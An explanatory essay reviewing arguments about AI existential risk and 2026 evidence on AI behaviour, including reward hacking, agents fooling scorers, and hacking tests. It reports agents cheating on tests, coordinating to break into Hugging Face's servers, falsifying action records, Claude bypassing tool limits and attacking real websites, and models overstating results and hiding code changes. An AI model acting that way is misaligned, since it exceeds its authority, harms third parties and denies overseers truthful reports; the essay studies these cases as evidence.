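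Even a huge multiplier soon runs into limits. Suppose the cost of training a given kind of model has been halving every year. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. If only five to ten more halvings were physically possible, they would be finished in about three to five weeks, though that could still be long enough for the leading developer to get far ahead of everyone else.

*AI 2027* imagines a company called OpenBrain, whose AI develops long-term goals of its own in 2027 and starts plotting against the company. Researchers discover that the AI has been lying about the results of work that might have exposed it. The news leaks and causes an outcry, but a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. In the scenario's darker ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the American government uses the AI throughout the military and lets it direct a rapid build-up of robots. When there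 are enough robots to replace human workers, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

This requires a lot to go wrong. AI has to take over AI research, and the gains have to continue until it is far beyond human ability. It has to have goals that conflict with human survival and hide them successfully. People also have to give it factories and access to the armed forces, although in the story they are eager to.

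The title has caused some confusion. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match humans at nearly everything, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have revised their forecasts several times since. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the company developing it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

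In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead also made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model, because they had previously left out the time it takes to train a new AI with each improved method. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they used to measure it showed no rise. Other misses they listed were that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's leading company and that China did not appear to have merged its AI projects into a single national effort. The forecasters' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

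One of their methods can be checked with simple arithmetic. Kokotajlo estimated that in August AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain is the speedup minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be just a year later. But if the gain was doubling every ten months, the date would be early 2030, and if the doubling stopped, the method would give no date.

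So far the scenario has predicted the speed of AI progress fairly well. Its accuracy about speed is much weaker evidence for its ending, which depends on what goals very capable AI systems would have and whether people would catch them misbehaving.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how humans could lose control without anyone plotting it. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an idea dies out unless people pass it on. AI could reduce this dependence on people in each case.

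The process might begin when a company replaces its accountants with cheaper AI. Its competitors have to do the same or charge more, and the change spreads to other jobs. If wages made up 60% of a country's income, and the economy then grew tenfold while total wages stayed the same, wages would fall to 6% of income. Workers could buy as much as before at the old prices, but companies running data centres would be bidding against them for land and electricity. Most companies would earn their money by selling to other automated companies, so they would give less weight to what households wanted.

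Governments could next come to depend less on their citizens. A government funded by income tax has good reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. It would have less reason to if it taxed a few AI companies instead, much as some oil-rich monarchies can ignore their subjects. People would also lose some of their power to protest, because a general strike does little damage when hardly anyone works, and robot police would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

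Culture is harder to measure. People already get some of their news and advice from AI, and they might eventually get most of their entertainment and friendship from it too. Ideas could then spread because they suited AI systems or the companies that run them, even if they did people no good. People would still vote, but more and more of their opinions would come from the AI systems their votes were supposed to help control.

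Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Rich automated companies could lobby for laws that favoured automation, and media written by AI could make those laws popular. A government that relied on the companies for its revenue would have little reason to resist. If one country held back, its rivals would overtake it.

Horses are a discouraging precedent for humans. As machines replaced them, their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, although nobody wished them harm. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. If they kept their property and votes, they could tax the machines and live well on the proceeds. They would have to arrange this while they still had some power, and make it last. Each person might also have a loyal AI adviser to warn them of the danger. That would help, but people have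 understood the danger of climate change for decades and still find it hard to act together.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which happen all at once like a nuclear war, from accumulative ones, which build up over years like a financial crisis. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that caution works badly against accumulative risks. If 1,000 new uses of AI each added a 0.05% chance of disaster, a regulator might reasonably approve every one, but the combined chance of disaster would be about 39%.

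Vredenburgh also worries that humans might survive for a very long time in misery. Cappelen and colleagues find this less likely than extinction, because AI systems that wanted our resources badly enough to push us down to bare subsistence would have little reason to stop there. This argument is reasonable for AI systems that compete with us on purpose, but less convincing for an economy that nobody is steering, which could leave people poor simply because they weren't needed.

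### Seizing power with obedient AI

Every dictator so far has needed other people's help, but an army of obedient machines would not refuse orders as people sometimes do. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment can increase the risk of people using AI to seize power. An AI capable of dominating humanity may take over if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people who control it can take over instead, perhaps by using it to manipulate the population into welcoming them as leaders. Alignment removes an obstacle for would-be dictators because they would have little use for an AI that ignored their orders.

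To see when this matters most, suppose pessimistically that any misaligned AI of this kind would take over, and that there's a 20% chance that people would use an aligned one to seize power.

| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Takeover by AI | Takeover by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 28% |

Better alignment raises the risk of a human takeover by half, but it still cuts the total takeover risk by nearly half. Alignment would increase the total risk only if an aligned AI were more likely to lead to a human takeover than a misaligned AI was to take over by itself.

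Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could, in principle, align AI without making misuse easier, though many current techniques probably do make it easier. For example, developers could train an AI to refuse to help with a coup, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a coup. People who want to give an AI control of weapons face the same problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making AI systems harder to manipulate, finding ways to restrain systems that developers don't fully trust, and above all good governance.

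Spreading powerful AI widely might stop any one group from dominating, but it would also give many more people the chance to try. Keeping it in a few hands risks letting those few dominate, as the happier ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. In that ending, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee happens to use its power mostly for good, but *AI 2027* warns that rulers in this position would no longer have to listen to the law, the public or even their former allies.

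### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities:

1. AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
3. Powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
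4. Powerful AI exists and some of it would like to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A future in which AI systems govern but leave people free to run their own lives does not count. They also consider survival over a few thousand years, which is much harder than surviving the 21st century.

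The first possibility would require the least effort. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. It includes learning, reasoning and creativity, and an AI that improved at each might not become "superintelligent" in any general sense. Some critics doubted language models would ever learn to plan well, or thought developers would run out of human writing to train them on.

These doubts are somewhat weaker now that AI agents can plan and finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. AI also may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AIs, each about as able as a human, running much of the economy and many weapons systems. A pause in progress would have to last a very long time to keep humanity safe. A 50-year halt in AI research would be a great relief to people alive today, but if research then recovered,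 the halt would not guarantee that humanity survives for thousands of years.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more persuasive reason to think AI will not become too powerful. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect it to change the world over decades, with people in control throughout.

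"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into a useful product and from getting people to change how they work, and argues that the last step is usually slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is slower still in medicine, where mistakes can seriously harm patients. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital.

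Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings more power. Nobody can predict an election perfectly, however clever they are, because the outcome depends on too many chance events. They expect AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Third, they argue that defences improve as well. A company can protect itself from fraudulent emails with filters and security checks, whether or not the AI that wrote them was well behaved. It can also limit what an AI can access and shut it off automatically when something looks wrong. Programmers can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society resilient than try to stop powerful AI from spreading.

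The most serious reply is that a rapid takeover might not depend on hospitals and factories adopting AI. An AI company can use its own AI for research as soon as it works, even if nobody else changes how they work. Its AI could become very powerful while most offices were still learning to use an older version. Gaining control of the physical world would take longer, so slow adoption would probably give people more time to respond, but that would help only if they used it.

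Some evidence from 2026 also counts against slow adoption. The AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But Narayanan and Kapoor could cite other evidence from the group's August update. Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as fast at coding, while a study by the research group METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI is changing their work.

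In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a forecast that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless countries agree to slow down. They also cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. They note that AI can both strengthen and undermine computer security, and some analysts worry that AI will make biological attacks easier to carry out than to prevent.

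In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they and several *AI 2027* authors agreed. Both sides accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if it could soon do everything humans can. They disagree mainly about how likely that is to happen.

Slow adoption is also little comfort to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because machines would still end up doing society's work even if the handover took 40 years.

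### Could humanity stop building it?

A ban would avoid the danger without anyone having to solve alignment. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on most software, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that are very difficult to make. Governments could monitor those chips or limit their production. Defining exactly what was illegal would be harder. Cappelen and colleagues consider banning AI above a certain level, banning machine learning altogether, and even banning programming languages. The first ban has no clear boundary, and a ban on programming languages seems very unlikely to last.

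The main obstacle to stopping AI development is that a company or country that stops gives up the benefits while its rivals continue to create the risk. When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Amodei, Musk and Altman supported slowing down in September 2026, but President Trump rejected the idea.

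Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence is a bad strategy even for a country that cares only about itself. The country could lose, start a war with a frightened rival, or win and then lose control of what it had built. They do not think China is yet bent on racing, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it. The slowdown in *AI 2040* relies on a similar bargain.

An accident might change people's minds about banning AI. The *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the age of passenger airships, and nuclear accidents have made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and nobody has banned either. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident would be most likely to lead to a ban if it was large and clearly caused by AI, and if engineers could not promise an easy fix. When OpenAI's agents broke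 into another company's servers in 2026, nobody died, and no ban followed.

Cappelen and colleagues worry that preventing one AI disaster could allow a worse one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans anything, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't want anyone to cause accidents, and they accept that many are still worth preventing. But they suggest that safety groups should also prepare to turn any accident into a lasting ban.

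Two other philosophers, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, think mass unemployment could serve as the warning instead. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, since the Luddites failed to stop the textile machines. They find one small success in New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But angry workers in America have little influence on policy in China, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to give up.

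### Goals that leave room for humans

Humanity could survive a powerful AI even if the AI were not perfectly moral. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or it might leave for space and not interfere with us.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the fear of AI domination is mistaken. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank. AI did not evolve that way, so it would not have the drive unless somebody built it in.

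LeCun is right that a clever machine need not be ambitious. But the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power doesn't depend on ambition, as Stuart Russell pointed out in a public exchange with LeCun the same year. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards. So their disagreement is about whether developers can add safeguards that work. Today's AI also learns from a vast amount of writing by people, who are social animals, so it could pick up some of their habits without anybody intending it.

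Cappelen and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so developers will train AI to promote some people's interests at the expense of others'. Computing also uses land and energy that humans want. Selection would also favor AI that stays on Earth, because a company whose AI harmlessly left for space would have nothing to sell and would go back to work on one that stayed.

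The philosopher Rory Svarc replies that conflict need not end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they rarely wipe one another out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fear of retaliation often holds countries back, and a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from us. But strong countries also have other reasons for restraint. Germany leaves Denmark alone even though Denmark could do it little damage, partly because both benefit from peace and trade. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that treating AI systems well, perhaps even giving them rights, could make conflict less likely.

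### Would humans notice in time?

Many people's first reaction is that we could just switch a dangerous AI off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". (By 2023 Schmidt was more worried, though mainly about people misusing AI.)

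In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue more carefully that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive. It would need them to generate its electricity and make its chips, much as we need plants to produce our oxygen. It could manage without people only if machines ran the whole economy. Long before then, they argue, people would have many chances to change course and could refuse to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

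This is a good argument that an AI wouldn't attack soon, but a patient AI could wait. In *AI 2027*, the AI also depends on humans at first, so it helps them build robots and attacks once it no longer needs them.

Swoboda and colleagues think the chances to intervene would be much less useful once superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself around the world. It might also become so important to banks and power grids that switching it off would be a disaster. They see more hope in stopping before anyone builds it, but doubt that people would recognise when to stop, because AI abilities can be hard to predict and companies have reasons to play down the danger. In *AI 2027*, people do find out that the AI has been lying to them, but in one of the two endings they carry on anyway.

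Some of this assumes that a superintelligence could do almost anything it wanted, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. But even if they are right, their argument has a gap, because noticing a problem helps only if people are willing to accept what they would lose by stopping it. People would have thousands of chances to intervene in gradual disempowerment, but continuing would look like the sensible choice nearly every time.

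Cappelen and colleagues argue that methods for detecting and disabling dangerous AI would have to be very reliable, because small risks add up. A 0.1% chance each year that humanity is destroyed comes to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years. To keep the total below 5% over 1,000 years, the yearly chance could be no higher than about one in 20,000. Every safeguard also depends on something fallible, such as a switch that can break or a supervisor who can get tired.

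AI could help to improve the safeguards, so the yearly risk might fall. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total risk would never go much above 18%, however long humanity lasted. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to change less smoothly, with new abilities sometimes arriving before the defences against them. They add that developers tend to treat the safety of one system as a reason to build a stronger one.

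### Multiplying the chances

In this framework, AI destroys humanity only if all four barriers fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves everyone. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance of holding, that chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%.

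They also work out the result for people who put their hopes in different barriers:

| Outlook | AI stays too weak | Humanity bans it | Its goals are compatible | Humans can disable it | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
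| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist's chance for each barrier is nine times the pessimist's, but the pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely.

The chances have to be conditional because the barriers can fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of working. If it works, people could switch AI off 90% of the time, since a friendly AI would let them. If it fails, they could do so only 10% of the time, because the AI would resist. The off switch therefore works half the time on average, but people need it only when alignment has failed, and then it fails 90% of the time. The chance that all four barriers fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 11.25%, nearly twice the original answer.

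Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of AI destroying humanity is probably at least 5%. Even someone 80% sure that scientific failure or a ban will stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough would have to put humanity's chance of surviving powerful AI at 75% to get the total risk down to 5%. They call this a strong commitment, but many people would readily accept it. If the same person put the chance of survival at 95%, the total risk would be 1%.

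The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a different objection in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He argues that the list of barriers may be incomplete, in which case the method overestimates the risk. For example, many superhuman AIs might exist at once, and the friendly ones might restrain the others. A fifth barrier with a 50% chance of holding would cut the estimated risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

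Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this possibility but are unsure how much it would help. If 60% of the AIs were friendly and all the AIs, including the hostile ones, settled their differences by bargaining, humans might keep roughly 60% of the world's resources, which is safer than a 60% chance of keeping everything. But the AIs might fight instead, and the hostile ones might be stronger because they had fewer restrictions. One hostile AI might also be able to kill everyone before the friendly ones could react.

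They accept that their method gives an upper limit, though they doubt they have missed much. Dung suggests combining it with methods like Carlsmith's, which may give a lower limit because they can leave out some ways things could go wrong. But the lower limit can turn out higher than the upper one. Carlsmith's later estimate was more than 10% by 2070, while the moderate optimist's upper limit is 6.25% over thousands of years. Different definitions of catastrophe might explain part of the gap, but the bigger reason is that people put very different guesses into the calculations.

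## What does the behaviour of AI systems so far show?

Some of the guesses in those calculations are about how AI systems already behave, so evidence can improve them. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in their instructions, but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. She therefore called arguments about future systems "somewhat speculative", though she thought nobody could confidently rule out the danger.

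There is much more AI behaviour to study now than there used to be. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments. Evidence from 2026 bears on four premises of the takeover argument: that training produces unintended goals, that AI systems act against restrictions, that they are good enough at something dangerous, and that they can speed up their own development.

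### Pleasing the grader

In training, rewards come from a grader, which may be a program or another AI. A model might learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its users want, and the difference is hard to see because a good grader rewards what users want. If a model learns that its grader rewards a certain style of code and starts writing that way, it may just have inferred that users like the style too.

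Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained models on invented documents to teach them that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers prefer another, then checked which preference the models followed. The models were versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader more often.

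This is fairly direct evidence that training can produce a goal nobody intended, but it comes from only one old model, which lacked the safety training that companies give the models they release. A model that writes code to suit its grader is no threat to anyone, but it is worrying that more training produced more of the behaviour.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. In the first experiments, agents had to write code that would pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Honest agents could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or point out that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so the researchers counted doing so as cheating.

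Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. The cause was a sentence telling the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When the researchers gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, which meant breaking an explicit rule.

Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

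The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. But the stakes were tiny, and a developer who reads the study can delete the sentence. The spread of cheating between agents will be harder to fix. If 7% of agents cheat alone, we might expect a team of 16 to contain about one cheat. But if the other 15 see that cheat accepted and 94% of them follow, about 15 of the 16 will cheat. Testing agents one at a time would badly underestimate how much they cheat in teams.

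### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into that summer, runs a website where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

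OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to extract a secret code, called a flag, from a program by using one particular flaw. ExploitGym's makers say this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and some had enough computing budget to run for days.

One agent worked for hours before concluding that its task was impossible. By then it had noticed that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software, so it asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

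The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so hundreds of them tried to fool this check. OpenAI was not using this check, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and by early on 12 July they had reached private databases. About 700 agents took part in all. Of the 533 active on the board during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

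Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying more to understand the scorer than to steal answers. In the reasoning they wrote for themselves before acting, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and took no part.

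The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another with a much larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents running out of time agreed to ruin their own chances to get information for the others. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after other agents urged it on.

At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified something. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people. This is only a little reassuring, because people depend on the same records to find out what agents have done.

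OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained full control of the shared software store, where agents were already leaving messages. Their heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Within a day, agents were writing to one another again.

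The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

The investigation has important limits. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its hacking safeguards turned off. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes, and the investigators worry that its summaries were too favourable to the agents or made them look more impressive than they were. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or the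 agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own systems.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a payment. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

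Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of them involved an invented tip to the police, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off web access for all its internal tests. Most of this behaviour looks like bypassing a restriction to finish a task quickly, which is bad for security but falls short of rebellion.

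Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left hacking exercises connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and that "the model believed it".

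An honest mistake doesn't seem to fully explain this behaviour, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow. They kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though they sometimes tried to end the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, and none of the copies tried to hide what it had done.

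A later review, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for testing, though models did exploit mistakes people had made in setting them up. Anthropic was checking its own products, so outside confirmation would be valuable, but a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to have published the experiment with Mythos 5.

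### How good are they at hacking?

An AI that wanted to take control would also need the ability to do it. Hacking is one of the easiest relevant abilities to test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether AI models could take it over without human help. Unlike an easier network AISI had used earlier, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the design had been through a security review.

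AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one. Progress had been very fast. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the easier network, and it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

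The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A security team might have detected and removed the model, though at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

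Twelve successes out of 12 would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. But that rate applies only to this network under these conditions. Tests on other systems give a less dramatic picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often two models succeeded in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
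|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

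These results make it hard to argue that AI systems are too incompetent to be dangerous. But they do not show that an AI could take over a country, because breaking into a company's network is very different from running its factories or persuading its staff to obey.

### How much AI research can AI do?

A rapid takeover becomes more plausible if AI can do most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its agents can already do. In October they finished, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

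The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of agent computing a day.

A simple calculation suggests that this is far from an explosion. If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, and she could hand 46% of the work to agents without checking any of it, she would work about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). For her to work 25 times as fast, the speed-up in the *AI 2027* scenario when AI does AI research better than any human, agents would have to do 96% of the work.

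Researchers probably choose tasks that they expect agents to manage, so even 1.9 may be too high. But the calculation leaves out the experiments that agents can run and that nobody would otherwise have had time for. A success rate that doubles in seven months could also soon make the calculation out of date.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed quickly, or the lab and Kavukcuoglu may have had different standards for "significant" and "major". Either way, the companies' impressions of their own progress are unreliable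 evidence.

The research group Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

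The test covered only one method, which is a small sample, and better models were available by December. It is still a useful check on OpenAI's figures. Finishing a set task in an afternoon is different from thinking of something new, and recursive self-improvement would probably require a lot of both.

### From a better score to lasting power

The agents at Hugging Face fit the definition of power-seeking fairly well. They gained access to another company's servers, to that company's detriment, to help achieve a goal that nobody had intended. In 2023, Hadshar could find no public example of misaligned power-seeking, but that claim would be hard to make today.

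But the agents sought this power for a very limited purpose. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating was looking for evidence that Hugging Face controlled the programs in its exercise. When it found none, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. An AI that wanted lasting control over the world would have had many other uses for a major company's servers. Agents also gave up their own runs for the project, which suggests that they valued survival only when it was useful to them. Omohundro's chess robot would also value survival only for its usefulness, but it would nearly always find survival useful.

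An AI that wants high scores could still come to want lasting power. If it cared about all its future scores, and not just the current one, it would have a reason to take permanent control of whatever produced them. Similarly, a student who will do anything for good marks might go from stealing an exam to blackmailing the examiner. The agents at Hugging Face gave no sign of planning that far ahead.

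Other evidence suggests that models can misbehave for reasons besides scores. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found models acting against users' instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model. For example, models altered records and hid a change to some code. Researchers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

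Nearly all the serious incidents happened in tests. Companies had switched off safeguards and told the models to hack something, which few ordinary users do. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of the kind it had disclosed in July, or about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it can.

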